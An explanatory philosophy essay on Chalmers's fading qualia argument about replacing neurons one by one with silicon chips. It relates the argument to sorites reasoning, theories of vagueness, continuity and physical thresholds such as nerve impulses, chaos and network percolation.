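# Physical Thresholds, Gradual Neuron Replacement and Whether Experience Can Fade by Small Steps

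## The replacement series and the dilemma it creates

Philosophers imagine replacing the cells of a conscious person's brain one by one with artificial parts that do the same work, and ask what would happen to the person's experience along the way. They use this thought experiment to test whether consciousness depends on what a brain is made of or only on how its parts interact. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gave the version that most later writers discuss. He concludes that the finished artificial brain would very probably be conscious. Otherwise experience would have to fade while the person went on sincerely describing it as vivid, or vanish when a single cell was replaced, and he finds both hard to believe.

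### Experience and functional organization

*Experience* here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and a creature is if there is something it is like to be that creature. Schwitzgebel's *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* argues that the most obvious ways of defining the term fail, and defines it by examples. Tasting coffee and feeling the pain of a stubbed toe are experiences, but as far as anyone can tell, the liver's filtering of blood is not. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. A person's qualia change when they look from a lemon to a lime.

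Chalmers specifies a *functional organization* by listing components, the states each can be in, and the rules for how each state depends on earlier states and inputs, and how outputs depend on states. The list doesn't include what the components are made of. For example, one turnstile might have a brass latch on a spring and another a plastic latch on a magnet. In both, a coin frees the latch and a push through the gate locks it again. At that level of description, the turnstiles are *functional isomorphs*, meaning that their parts have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs.

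Isomorphs must be in corresponding states at the time in question, since a sleeping twin may share a waking person's wiring without sharing her experiences. Chalmers also requires a description detailed enough to fix all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. Describing a brain as two interacting hemispheres would leave out most of what a person can do, but he thinks the level of individual neurons is probably detailed enough.

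Chalmers's principle of *organizational invariance* is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. If a woman is looking at a ripe tomato, a silicon isomorph of her brain in the corresponding state has the same experience of red.

Many philosophers have found this incredible. Ned Block pointed out that the population of China could in principle act out the organization of a brain, and thought it bizarre that a group mind should result. John Searle made a similar point with water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. Since both sides rely on intuition rather than measurement, he looks for an argument that does not depend on how odd the finished system seems, and considers the systems between it and the original brain.

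### From one neuron to the whole brain

Chalmers tells the story about himself. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls the biological subject Dave, which is easier to follow. Dave is at a basketball game, where he sees the players' bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. Robot, at the far end of the series, is a functional isomorph of Dave with silicon chips in place of neurons. It receives the same inputs and behaves in the same way. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that Robot has no experience at all.

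The first system after Dave has a chip in place of one neuron. Tiny transducers on the chip convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that the neuron would have received into a digital signal. The chip computes a response, and other devices convert this into electrical and chemical output for the neighbouring cells. As long as the chip's outputs depend on its inputs as the neuron's did, the organization of the whole system stays the same.

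In the next system, chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons. The two chips no longer need chemistry to communicate, so a digital connection replaces the transducers between them. Later systems contain larger and larger groups of chips, with biochemistry remaining only where a group meets living tissue. The last system has no neurons. If the glial cells that surround neurons also contribute to the brain's processing, Chalmers replaces them as well. The body stays connected throughout, so every system in the series can watch the game and shout about it.

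Joe is somewhere near the middle of the series, part neuron and part silicon. He is also a functional isomorph of Dave, so he praises the same vivid uniforms and complains of the same headache. What is it like to be Joe?

Chalmers credits the scenario to Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), Steven Savitt (1980 in his footnote, 1982 in his list of references), Tom Cuda (1985) and Searle (1992), among others. Pylyshyn imagined chips replacing brain cells one by one, and predicted that the brain's owner would "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now". Searle described the process from the patient's point of view. The patient finds his field of experience shrinking, and hears his own voice, no longer under his control, tell the doctors that he sees a red object. Chalmers's contribution was to turn the series into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that Robot lacks experience.

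### The dilemma

The argument is a *reductio*: it assumes the view it opposes and draws out an unwelcome consequence.

1. Suppose that Robot, though a functional isomorph of Dave, has no experience.
2. Dave has rich experience, and a series of small replacements, each of which preserves functional organization, leads from Dave to Robot.
3. So either experience fades gradually along the series until none is left (*fading qualia*), or rich experience ends at a single small step (*suddenly disappearing qualia*).
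4. Suddenly disappearing qualia are very implausible.
5. Fading qualia are very implausible.
6. So Robot very probably does have experience.

Chalmers argues against a sudden end to experience. If there were one, replacing a single neuron would extinguish a whole field of experience, and an experimenter could switch the basketball game on and off in Dave's mind by switching between the neuron and its chip. Any point chosen for the break, whether with 50 or 25 per cent of the neurons left, would be arbitrary. The experimenter could also replace the neuron bit by bit, until a few molecules made the difference between a rich experience and none. Chalmers thinks laws of nature with such a jump would be unlike any others we know.

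Chalmers argues against fading by asking what Joe's experience would have to be like. Perhaps Joe sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roar, and feels a mild twinge where Dave has a headache. Joe would then be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, while reasoning as well as Dave does. Chalmers doubts that a rational conscious being could be so mistaken about its own experience.

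In the teaching handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises: (1) if a functional isomorph without experience is possible, then fading qualia are possible, and (2) fading qualia are not possible. This is a fair summary of what Chalmers emphasizes, but it leaves the case against a sudden end to experience implicit in the support for the first premise. Readers who think abrupt change is common in nature will want that case stated explicitly.

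Chalmers asks whether the actual laws of nature allow a Robot without experience or a Joe with faded experience. He grants that one can describe either case, and that the descriptions may contain no contradiction. But one can also describe a universe in which relativity is false, and nobody takes that as evidence against relativity. His argument concerns plausibility and is not a proof. An opponent may still hold that Robot has no experience, but must then accept one of two things that Chalmers considers much less likely than a conscious Robot.

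Chalmers extends the series by replacing each neuron with a tiny person, one at a time. The result is very like Block's population of China, and he accepts that it would be conscious. The fading qualia argument concerns whether Robot has experience, and leaves open whether Robot sees red where Dave does or some other colour. Chalmers addresses that question with a companion argument, *dancing qualia*, in which a switch moves one person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon copy of it. In 1995 he thought dancing qualia the more powerful argument, but according to Mogensen he now regards fading qualia as the stronger.

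### Whether a chip could do a neuron's work

All of this depends on there being such a series. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) denies that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in other materials makes sense. He argues that functional similarity is a matter of degree, that a replacement will always differ slightly, perhaps by a millisecond or a few ions, and that these differences accumulate as the replacements go on. He acknowledges the influence of Cao (2022), who argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that the brain's functions themselves limit what could perform them, because its metabolism and information processing are inseparable and much of its activity goes beyond all-or-nothing electrical signals. She notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a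 great deal of computation, and suggests that some simulations may be physically impossible in the time and space available.

Chalmers anticipated doubts of this sort. He writes that people already have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle against an artificial neuron. Even if a practical obstacle arose, such as a chip that would not fit into the space, he argues that gradual replacement would surely still be possible between *some* pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to accept organizational invariance for those pairs and deny it for the rest. The principle is also conditional: *if* a system is a functional isomorph of a conscious one, it has the same experiences. So if silicon cannot do what neurons do, no silicon isomorph of Dave exists, and the principle does not apply to silicon. Cao says explicitly that her argument is compatible with the principle.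 Mogensen makes the same observation before attacking the fading qualia argument on other grounds.

Chalmers further replied, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) and later in discussion with Godfrey-Smith, that neurons are noisy. The same cell in the same situation will give a range of outputs, so a chip whose output falls within that range does as well as the neuron can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single operations misses what matters. A neuron's activity changes how it later behaves, and it does not respond twice in the same way to the same stimulus. Small differences therefore compound over time, and he counts this as one more functional difference between living and artificial systems.

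Godfrey-Smith claims only that the usual argument against biological materials mattering for experience fails, not that he has shown they matter. In an earlier paper, *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he says that as the neurons are replaced, the system must work and behave more and more differently, and nothing compels us to believe that it keeps the kind of experience characteristic of human life. If he is right and the changes are large, the dilemma loses much of its force, since people who grow drowsy also lose experience and function together, and nobody finds that paradoxical. But if Joe sees only pale pink and praises the vivid red uniforms three milliseconds later than Dave would have, he is still badly wrong about his own experience. To make fading unremarkable, the accumulated differences would have to show up in what Joe can discriminate, judge and report, and an argument from timing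 and ions does not establish that they would. The objection does more damage to the use of the argument than to the principle, because an engineer who builds an approximate copy of a brain cannot appeal to a principle about exact isomorphs without some further reason to think that the approximation is close enough.

### A little bit pregnant

Just as nobody is a little bit pregnant, it may seem that a creature either has experience or lacks it, with nothing in between. This comparison can express two different claims.

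Two claims about experience need to be distinguished. The first is that experience does not come in degrees, so no conscious creature is less conscious than another, just as no pregnant woman is less pregnant than another. The second is that experience has no borderline cases, so every creature at every moment either definitely has experience or definitely does not. Neither claim entails the other. Speed comes in degrees, yet in elementary mechanics a car is always either moving or at rest. Being a house has borderline cases, because at some stage of building there may be no fact about whether the half-built shell is a house yet, but no finished house is more of a house than another.

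*The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the philosophy site The Brains Blog, claims both that any given mental state either is or isn't phenomenally conscious and that talk of degrees of phenomenal consciousness makes no sense. The post allows that *wakefulness* comes in degrees. A patient going under anaesthetic may be barely awake, but there is still definitely something it is like to be barely awake.

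That example bears on Joe, whose pale pink and distant rumble are weak experiences but still experiences in the full sense. So someone who denies that consciousness has degrees can still accept fading qualia as Chalmers describes them, with colours and sounds growing poorer from one system to the next. They cannot accept that Joe is only partly conscious. Their denial is itself disputed. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that the most prominent objections to such degrees are unsustainable, and that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

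Antony defends the claim about borderline cases in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), arguing that the concept of a conscious state is sharp because borderline cases of it fail some of the conditions for being conceivable. If every system in the series definitely has experience or definitely lacks it, and Robot lacks it, then at least one replacement turns a system with experience into one without. This is so even if experience has been fading all along. In that case, the replacement might remove only the last faint trace of pink, rather than the whole basketball game, as it would on the other horn of the dilemma.

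## Small steps, the sorites and continuity

It is hard to believe that replacing any one neuron could end a person's experience. Anyone who trusts this thought has a quick argument that Robot is conscious, and never needs to ask what Joe sees:

1. Dave is conscious.
2. Replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same work never turns a conscious system into one without experience.
3. So Robot is conscious.

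It follows by induction that Robot is conscious. Dave is conscious, so the system with one chip is, so the system with two chips is, and so on through about 10<sup>11</sup> steps to Robot.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, state the replacement argument in nearly this form in order to reject it. In their version, the first replacement changes so little that the person's consciousness stays the same, and repeating the step until no neurons remain yields a silicon brain that must also be conscious. They hold that only living systems, which continually produce and maintain themselves, can be subjects of experience. They reply that each replacement severs a piece of a living stream of consciousness, so experience begins to fade while behaviour stays the same.

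Bekkers and Ciaunica direct this reply at the conclusion, but it applies to the opening step. If each replacement left consciousness *exactly* the same, the silicon brain's consciousness would be exactly the same as Dave's, because exact sameness is preserved over any number of steps. But negligible changes can add up to a total loss, as when something loses one hundred-billionth of its original amount a hundred billion times.

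### Neurons and grains

Arguments of this kind are called *sorites* arguments, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. A million grains of wheat make a heap. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap. So 999,999 grains make a heap, and so do 999,998, and so on down to a single grain. Substituting "conscious system" for "heap" and "replacing a neuron" for "taking away a grain" gives the argument about Dave and Robot.

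The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for a sorites. The cases must form an ordered series. Neighbouring cases must differ so little that a word which applies to one seems bound to apply to the other, a property Crispin Wright called *tolerance*. And the word must be true at one end of the series and false at the other.

The replacement series is ordered and its steps are tiny, but whether "conscious" is false of Robot is disputed. Anyone can see that a single grain isn't a heap, so we know that the argument about wheat has a false premise before we know what is wrong with it. Nobody can see in the same way whether Robot is conscious, so the argument about Dave might be sound even though the one about wheat isn't.

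The heap does weaken the support for the premise about single replacements. People accept that premise because such a small change doesn't seem able to matter, but the same feeling about grains leads them to a falsehood. The premise also implies that putting one neuron back never creates experience. If we started from a Robot without experience and restored its neurons one by one, we would have to conclude that Dave has no experience either. So anyone who thinks that Robot lacks experience has to reject the premise.

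### Counting the steps

Suppose the series from Dave to Robot has *N* replacements, and *r* measures how rich each system's experience is, with 1 for Dave and 0 for Robot. The drops in *r* must add up to 1, so if they are equal, each is 1/*N*. Replacing the brain in ten large pieces then lowers *r* by a tenth at each step, while replacing it neuron by neuron lowers *r* by one part in a hundred billion.

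Now suppose we instead assign each system a 1 if it has any experience at all and a 0 if it has none. This number cannot fall by less than 1, so the whole drop must happen at a single replacement, whether the series has ten steps or a hundred billion.

This is why Chalmers considers replacements smaller than a neuron. An opponent might accept that one neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none, since a neuron is a complicated living cell, but this is harder to believe of a thousandth of a neuron. With a thousand bits to each neuron, *N* rises to 10<sup>14</sup>. If experience fades evenly, each step now removes a thousandth of what it did before, but if rich experience ends all at once, one step still removes all of it. Smaller steps therefore make fading smoother and a sudden end stranger. Larger steps do the opposite, and if surgeons swapped the entire brain in a single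 operation, nobody would find it odd that the operation made a large difference.

### The continuity result

Even molecular replacements happen in separate steps, and mathematically, any function on a set of separate points is continuous. So to ask whether experience depends continuously on physical make-up, we need a path without gaps. Suppose that a surgeon installs a chip beside the neuron it will replace, and adds a dial that sets how much of the outgoing signal comes from the chip. The neuron and the chip produce the same signal, so any mixture of the two is also the same, and the rest of the brain receives the same input at every setting. When the dial is turned all the way, the neuron no longer contributes to the outgoing signal. Turning such a dial for one neuron after another leads from Dave to Robot without a jump.

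Let *t* be the position along this path, from 0 at Dave to 1 at Robot, and let *f*(*t*) be 1 if the system at *t* has experience and 0 if it doesn't. The function *f* is continuous if we can keep its change as small as we like by making the change in *t* small enough. Since *f* is always 0 or 1, any change in its value is a change of 1. So if *f* is continuous, every point on the path has a short stretch around it on which *f* stays the same.

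Suppose *f* is 1 at Dave and 0 at Robot. The unbroken run of 1s that starts at Dave must end at some point *s*. If *f*(*s*) is 1, then *f* is still 1 a little beyond *s*, and the run doesn't end there. If *f*(*s*) is 0, then *f* is already 0 a little before *s*, and the run ended earlier. Both cases contradict the choice of *s*, so *f* must be 1 all the way to Robot.

The result holds for more than lines. A range is *connected* if it can't be divided into two non-empty parts so that every point is some distance from the part it isn't in. A continuous function from a connected range to the two values 0 and 1 is constant, because if it took both values it would divide the range this way. In *A Topological Sorites* (2010), Weber and Colyvan used this kind of reasoning to build a version of the sorites that doesn't depend on counting grains. If a word's application never changes within a small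 enough neighbourhood of each point, and the range is connected, then its application never changes across the range.

It follows that three claims about the path from Dave to Robot cannot all be true:

- **On or off:** every system on the path either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it.
- **Continuity:** whether a system has experience depends continuously on its physical make-up.
- **Difference:** Dave has experience and Robot has none.

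Any two of them are consistent, and the main positions in the debate differ over which to give up.

Chalmers rejects Difference. If organizational invariance is true, every system on the path has Dave's experiences, and *f* is 1 throughout. Panpsychists, who think everything has some experience, also take *f* to be constant. So do eliminativists, who think nothing, including Dave, has any.

People who think that rich experience ends suddenly give up Continuity. So do people who think that it fades, if they also hold that every system definitely has some experience or definitely has none. When a bath drains, the volume of water falls continuously to zero, but "there is water in the bath" is true until the last drop has gone and false afterwards. In the same way, *r* could fall smoothly to 0 while the answer to "is there any experience here?" switches from yes to no when *r* reaches 0. The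 continuity result alone therefore gives no reason to prefer fading to a sudden end, since the *presence* of experience jumps in both cases, although only a sudden end makes its *richness* jump too.

Bekkers and Ciaunica's view implies this sort of jump in presence. They treat being a subject as binary, because they think a self-maintaining boundary is either there or not, but they allow the richness of a subject's experience to vary by degrees. They also think that Dave is a subject and Robot isn't, so the subject must cease to exist at some point on the path, however faint its experience has become by then.

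Chalmers's complaint about "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature" concerns a jump in the richness of experience. In a footnote he considers the reply that, in some physical systems, a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another. He answers that the second quantity still passes through the values in between, so experience would still fade on this comparison. He adds that such sensitivity generally arises when many gradual dependencies combine, that every fundamental law known so far is continuous in this way, and that "there is no way to compound continuity into discontinuity".

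Mathematically, this holds for any finite chain, since a continuous function of a continuous function is itself continuous. It can fail for the limit of an infinite sequence. The functions *x*, *x*<sup>2</sup>, *x*<sup>3</sup> and so on are all continuous between 0 and 1, but as the power grows they approach a function that is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at the end. This exception matters for physical systems given a long time to settle, where a tiny difference in conditions can decide where they end up. It does not by itself show that experience behaves like such a system, and an opponent of Chalmers would need a reason to think it does.

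The remaining option is to give up On or off and say that for some systems on the path there is no definite answer. Rizza (2013) suggests something similar in *Deconstructing a topological sorites*. He thinks Weber and Colyvan's argument may support the claim that sorites paradoxes cannot arise in a "cohesive" setting, roughly one where a continuum never splits cleanly into two parts. Such a setting has no sharp two-valued function to run the argument on.

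### Whether Chalmers's argument is a sorites

Some critics objected that Chalmers's argument was a sorites, no better than the one about heaps. He replied that sorites arguments work by ignoring a continuum between two apparent opposites. His own argument accepts that there may be a continuum between Dave and Robot, but rejects the cases in the middle because Joe would be wrong about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers doesn't rely on the premise that one replacement never removes experience. By allowing for the sake of argument that experience might fade, Chalmers allows that one replacement might take a system from a faint experience to none. Mogensen also notes that Chalmers elsewhere calls it odd that adding a single element to a system could determine whether it can be conscious, so he has some sympathy for the premise.

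We can test the reply by stating the argument in terms of *r*. Suppose that *r* falls to 0 by the end of the series and that no single replacement lowers it by more than 0.1. Let Joe be the first system whose *r* is 0.3 or less. The system before Joe was above 0.3, so Joe has between 0.2 and 0.3 of Dave's richness. If Chalmers's objection rules out Joe, and no replacement lowers *r* by more than 0.1, then *r* never reaches 0 and Robot has experience.

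The same reasoning applied to wheat leads to no absurd conclusion. As we take grains one at a time from a pile of a million, we must at some point have between 200,000 and 300,000 left, and nobody has a reason to rule out a pile of that size. Chalmers does offer a reason to rule out Joe. It may be a bad reason, but an opponent has to show that it is, or show that one replacement can make a large difference, and comparing the argument to the heap does neither.

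Chalmers is right that his argument isn't a sorites, but his reply doesn't adequately distinguish two kinds of middle case. The continuum he accepts runs from vivid experiences to faint ones, and a faint experience is definitely an experience. His example of a continuum, however, is the one between heaps and non-heaps, where a borderline case is a pile for which the question "is this a heap?" may have no definite answer. If the same is true of Joe, he has no definite value of *r*, and we cannot accuse him of seeing pale pink and calling it bright red. Mogensen's answer to Chalmers relies on this distinction. How well such an answer works depends on what a borderline case is, and philosophers disagree about that.

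### Three theories of vagueness and one heap

Take a pile of 100 grains of rice and remove them one at a time. Suppose competent speakers all call it a heap while it has 60 grains or more, and all deny that it is one when it has 20 or fewer. Between 21 and 59 grains, they hesitate and disagree.

**Epistemicism** is the view that the word "heap" has a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. Perhaps 37 grains make a heap and 36 do not. Every statement that a given pile is a heap is then either true or false, and the sorites fails because one of its steps is false. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, thinks that the way speakers use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. In his view, we cannot know the boundary because knowledge needs a margin for error. To know that 37 grains make a heap, you would also have to be right about piles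 you can hardly tell apart from it, and you would be wrong if you called 36 grains a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even epistemicists admit that the view is intuitively implausible. It is attractive because it leaves ordinary logic unchanged.

**Supervaluationism** is the view that our use of "heap" doesn't settle on one boundary, but allows many acceptable ways of making the word precise. In this example there are forty, from requiring at least 21 grains to requiring at least 60. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Seventy grains make a heap" is true. "Fifty grains make a heap" is neither, because it is true if the minimum is 45 and false if the minimum is 55.

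On each way of making "heap" precise, some number of grains makes a heap and one grain fewer doesn't. So "there is a smallest heap" is true, although it isn't true of any particular number that it is the smallest. The sorites premise that removing one grain never makes the difference is therefore false, but nobody can point to a grain whose removal makes the difference. Mogensen points out that a supervaluationist about experience has to say, likewise, that experience ends between some system in the replacement series and the next, although there is no pair of systems of which this is true.

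Theories of **degrees of truth** allow a statement to be more or less true. Mogensen describes one method, which sets the degree to the share of acceptable sharpenings on which the statement holds. Thirty of the forty minimums in the example are 50 or lower, so "fifty grains make a heap" is true to degree 0.75. "Thirty grains make a heap" is true to degree 0.25. Between 60 grains and 20, each removal lowers the degree by 0.025. Each step of the sorites in that region, such as "if fifty grains make a heap, forty-nine do", is true to degree 0.975. This explains why every step looks acceptable and why forty in a row lead from a truth to a falsehood.

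Degree theorists disagree about compound statements. Vásconez (2006), in *Contradictorial Gradualism vs. Discontinuism*, gives "not *p*" the value 1 minus the value of *p*, and "*p* and *q*" the lower of their two values. If a pile of 40 grains is a heap to degree 0.5, then on his rules "this is a heap and it is not a heap" is also true to degree 0.5. He accepts this and thinks borderline cases really are contradictory to a degree. If we count sharpenings instead, the same sentence has degree 0 because it is false on every one of them.

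Vásconez groups epistemicism and supervaluationism together as "discontinuism" because he thinks both leave a sharp cut-off between the things that have a property and the things that lack it. His own theory still has a threshold. In his series of 101 objects, which runs from a perfect example of a property to something that lacks it altogether, the second-to-last object has the property to degree 0.01. He counts any degree above 0 as true to some extent, so the final step goes from a statement that is slightly true to one that is wholly false.

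## How a small physical change can have a large effect

Small physical changes often have large effects, so an opponent of Chalmers might argue that replacing a single neuron could end rich experience. Chalmers answers in a footnote that such effects still pass through intermediate values, so this would still be a case of fading qualia. He thinks only a discontinuity in a fundamental law could end rich experience in one tiny step.

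The law in question might not be a law of physics. Chalmers thinks that experience depends on physical properties according to laws that may be as basic as gravity. Nobody has written down such a law, so his expectation that it would be continuous is an extrapolation from physics. Aides questions this extrapolation in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*. Chalmers holds that physics alone gives no reason to expect experience at all, so it is unclear what we can learn from physics about how experience would disappear. This weakens the argument for continuity, though a jump would still be unlike anything in the laws we know.

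Aides also offers the photoelectric effect as a counterexample. Light frees an electron from a metal only if the light's frequency is above a threshold. Frequency varies continuously, yet an electron either leaves or stays. Part of this example fits the footnote, since the energy of the freed electron starts from zero at the threshold and grows smoothly above it. Whether an electron leaves is still all-or-nothing, but quantum theory gives a probability that it leaves, and this probability varies smoothly. So a continuous law need not produce intermediate cases. An opponent could suppose that the chance of having rich experience falls smoothly from 1 to 0 along the series, with no faint experience anywhere. This view is odd, because two physically identical systems could then differ in whether they had any experience, but it doesn't require a jump in a law.

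### The nerve impulse

Physiologists call the nerve impulse an all-or-none event. When a stimulus raises the voltage across a neuron's membrane, channels open and let in sodium ions, which raise the voltage further and open more channels. Meanwhile, potassium ions flow out and lower it. If the stimulus leaves the voltage just below threshold, the outward flow is larger than the inward flow, and the voltage returns to rest after a small bump. A slightly stronger stimulus can take the voltage past threshold, where the inward flow is larger and the voltage shoots up by roughly 100 millivolts before it recovers.

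In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for this process in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. FitzHugh (1955), in *Mathematical Models of Threshold Phenomena in the Nerve Membrane*, asked what sort of threshold the equations contain. A standard theorem says that if a system's equations are smooth enough, its state at any fixed later time depends continuously on its starting state. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations meet this condition, so the response at any fixed time cannot jump as the starting state changes, and responses of every size must exist between the small bump and the full impulse. FitzHugh called this a *quasi threshold*.

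FitzHugh used computer calculations by Kenneth Cole to illustrate how steeply the response depends on the starting voltage. Two starting voltages that differed by 0.1 microvolts led to voltages 98 millivolts apart after 7.9 milliseconds, an almost millionfold increase in the difference. To get a response of intermediate size, an experimenter would have to hit a starting voltage within that 0.1-microvolt gap. But FitzHugh calculated that random thermal motion shifts the voltage of the piece of membrane by about 0.17 microvolts, more than the width of the gap. This could explain why a nerve fibre fires only some of the time when it repeatedly receives the same near-threshold shock. Lecar and Nossal later derived how the probability of firing rises with the strength of the stimulus in a noisy fibre.

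Intermediate responses do exist. In *Impulses and Physiological States in Theoretical Models of Nerve Membrane*, FitzHugh reported that he and Henry Antosiewicz had obtained impulses of intermediate size from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in 1959 by setting the stimulus extremely accurately on a digital computer. In a simplified two-variable model, he labelled the region these responses pass through "No Man's Land". *A minimal model for synaptic integration in simple neurons* (2020) reports that, in a model of the same family, an input of 0.02 produces a small response and an input of 0.0206662 an intermediate one. In *Nerve membrane excitation without threshold* (1970), Cole, Guttman and Bezanilla kept the voltage uniform across a piece of squid membrane and found, in both experiments and calculations, that the size of the response varied continuously with the stimulus.

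Chalmers is right about the best-known all-or-none event in biology. But if experience depended this steeply on the number of chips, a series that replaced one neuron at a time might skip the intermediate region and so leave out Joe. Chalmers could include him by taking smaller steps, and his argument only needs Joe to be possible. Thermal noise would make it hard to keep Joe in that intermediate state, though. Someone whose experience is faint for only a few milliseconds, before it becomes vivid or disappears, has no time to look at the uniforms and misjudge his experience of them.

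### Chaos

The nerve impulse amplifies small differences only near its threshold, whereas a chaotic system amplifies them in almost every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes the usual form of this *sensitive dependence*. If two starting states differ by δ<sub>0</sub>, after a time *t* they differ by about δ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>λ*t*</sup>, where λ measures how fast they separate. The growth stops once the states are as far apart as the system allows.

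Suppose a weather model has a growth rate λ of 1 per day, and a difference of 1 means two forecasts have nothing in common. An initial difference of one millionth then grows to 1 in about 14 days. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller adds only about 7 days. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. An initial difference δ<sub>0</sub> reaches a tolerance Δ after a time of about (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>), provided that both are small.

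For the two forecasts to differ by less than 0.01 on day 20, the initial difference must be below about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. That is very small, but for any tolerance and any given day, a small enough initial difference keeps the forecasts within that tolerance. The state on a given day therefore depends continuously on the initial state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard had distinguished sensitive but continuous dependence from discontinuous dependence by 1922.

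Edward Lorenz, whose work on weather models founded the modern study of chaos, proposed in 1969 that some fluids might be predictable only up to a fixed time, however small the initial error. A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes. On the usual estimate, an eddy half as large as another takes 0.63 times as long to turn over. Suppose an error needs about one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies take a time *T* to turn over, the total time for the error to spread through all the sizes is *T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63<sup>2</sup> + …), which never exceeds about 2.7*T* however small the eddies in which the error began. Beyond that time, a more accurate start wouldn't improve the prediction, so the fluid's state at a fixed later time would no longer depend continuously on its starting state.

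This is a counterexample to the claim that continuous steps can't combine into a discontinuity, but it requires eddies that keep getting smaller without limit. In a real fluid, viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, and below that size errors grow exponentially as before. This restores continuity, though nobody could make use of it. Valadão and colleagues consider a wind of 10 metres per second over a kilometre, for which *T* is 100 seconds. On their formula, for an error to stay below the speed of the smallest eddies for those 100 seconds, it would have to start smaller than that speed by a factor of about *e*<sup>31,600</sup>. *From the butterfly effect to intrinsic randomness* (2020) remarks that an unprepared observer might be unable to tell the two kinds of unpredictability apart.

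Chaos is a poor model for the end of experience. Two forecasts that have diverged predict rain in different places, but both predict ordinary weather. Similarly, a chaotic difference between Dave and his neighbour in the series might lead them to think of different things a minute later, but it gives no reason to expect that one would have a rich experience and the other none.

### A sharp onset that starts from nothing

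Some systems have a property only beyond a sharp threshold, and have very little of it just past that threshold. The standard example is a network of dots with links between randomly chosen pairs, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. Let *c* be the average number of links per dot, and *S* the share of dots in the largest connected cluster.

In a very large network, a dot has on average *cS* links into the largest cluster. Because the links are random, the chance that it has none is *e*<sup>−*cS*</sup>. A dot without such a link is outside the cluster, and the share of dots outside is 1 − *S*. So

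*S* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*cS*</sup>.

*S* = 0 always solves this equation. If *c* is 1 or less, it is the only solution, because 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> is smaller than *x* for every positive *x*. Above 1 there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the cluster:

| Average links per dot, *c* | Share in the largest cluster, *S* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.001 | 0.002 |
| 1.01 | 0.02 |
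| 1.1 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.80 |

The large cluster appears at exactly *c* = 1, but its size grows continuously from zero. Just above this threshold, *S* is approximately 2(*c* − 1), so we can make it as small as we like by choosing *c* close enough to 1.

Suppose the richness of experience behaved like *S*, with *c* falling from 2 to below 1 as chips replaced neurons. Experience would end at an exact point, and the decline would be steepest towards the end, but some systems would still have a little experience. Systems with a richness between 0.2 and 0.3, for example, would have *c* between 1.12 and 1.19. These systems are versions of Joe, so in this case the footnote is correct that a sharp threshold for the presence of experience is compatible with fading, and the opponent cannot use such a threshold to avoid it.

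The network does help the opponent against Chalmers's other objection, that any cut-off would be arbitrary, because the threshold at *c* = 1 has an explanation. If we start at one dot and follow its links outwards, each dot we reach leads on average to *c* new ones. The search soon ends if *c* is below 1, but may go on indefinitely if *c* is above 1. A cut-off for experience at 25 per cent neurons looks arbitrary because nobody has a theory that implies it. A good theory that did so would remove the objection, but an opponent without one can't yet use this reply.

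### Why finite systems have no perfectly sharp transitions

Only an infinite network has an exact threshold at *c* = 1. In a network of *N* dots, we can calculate the largest cluster's average share of the dots by listing every possible pattern of links, multiplying the share in each pattern by that pattern's probability, and adding the results. Each probability varies smoothly with *c*, and the list is finite, so the average varies smoothly too. At *c* = 1 the largest cluster typically has on the order of *N*<sup>2/3</sup> dots, which is roughly 10 per cent of a thousand dots or 1 per cent of a million. A graph of the average share against *c* bends gradually around the threshold, and the bend gets tighter as *N* grows.

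Phase transitions, such as water boiling or a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, work in a similar way. Physicists derive a material's properties from its *partition function*, which adds up a term *e*<sup>−*E*/*kT*</sup> for each possible state, where *E* is the energy of the state, *T* the temperature and *k* a constant. In a simple model of a magnet, each of *N* atoms points up or down, so the sum has 2<sup>*N*</sup> terms. Each term is smooth and positive at temperatures above zero, so the sum is too. The free energy is −*kT* times the logarithm of this sum, so it is also smooth. But thermodynamics describes a phase transition by a *singularity*, a point at which the free energy stops being smooth. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) explains that the free energy can have a singularity only in the limit where *N* goes to infinity.

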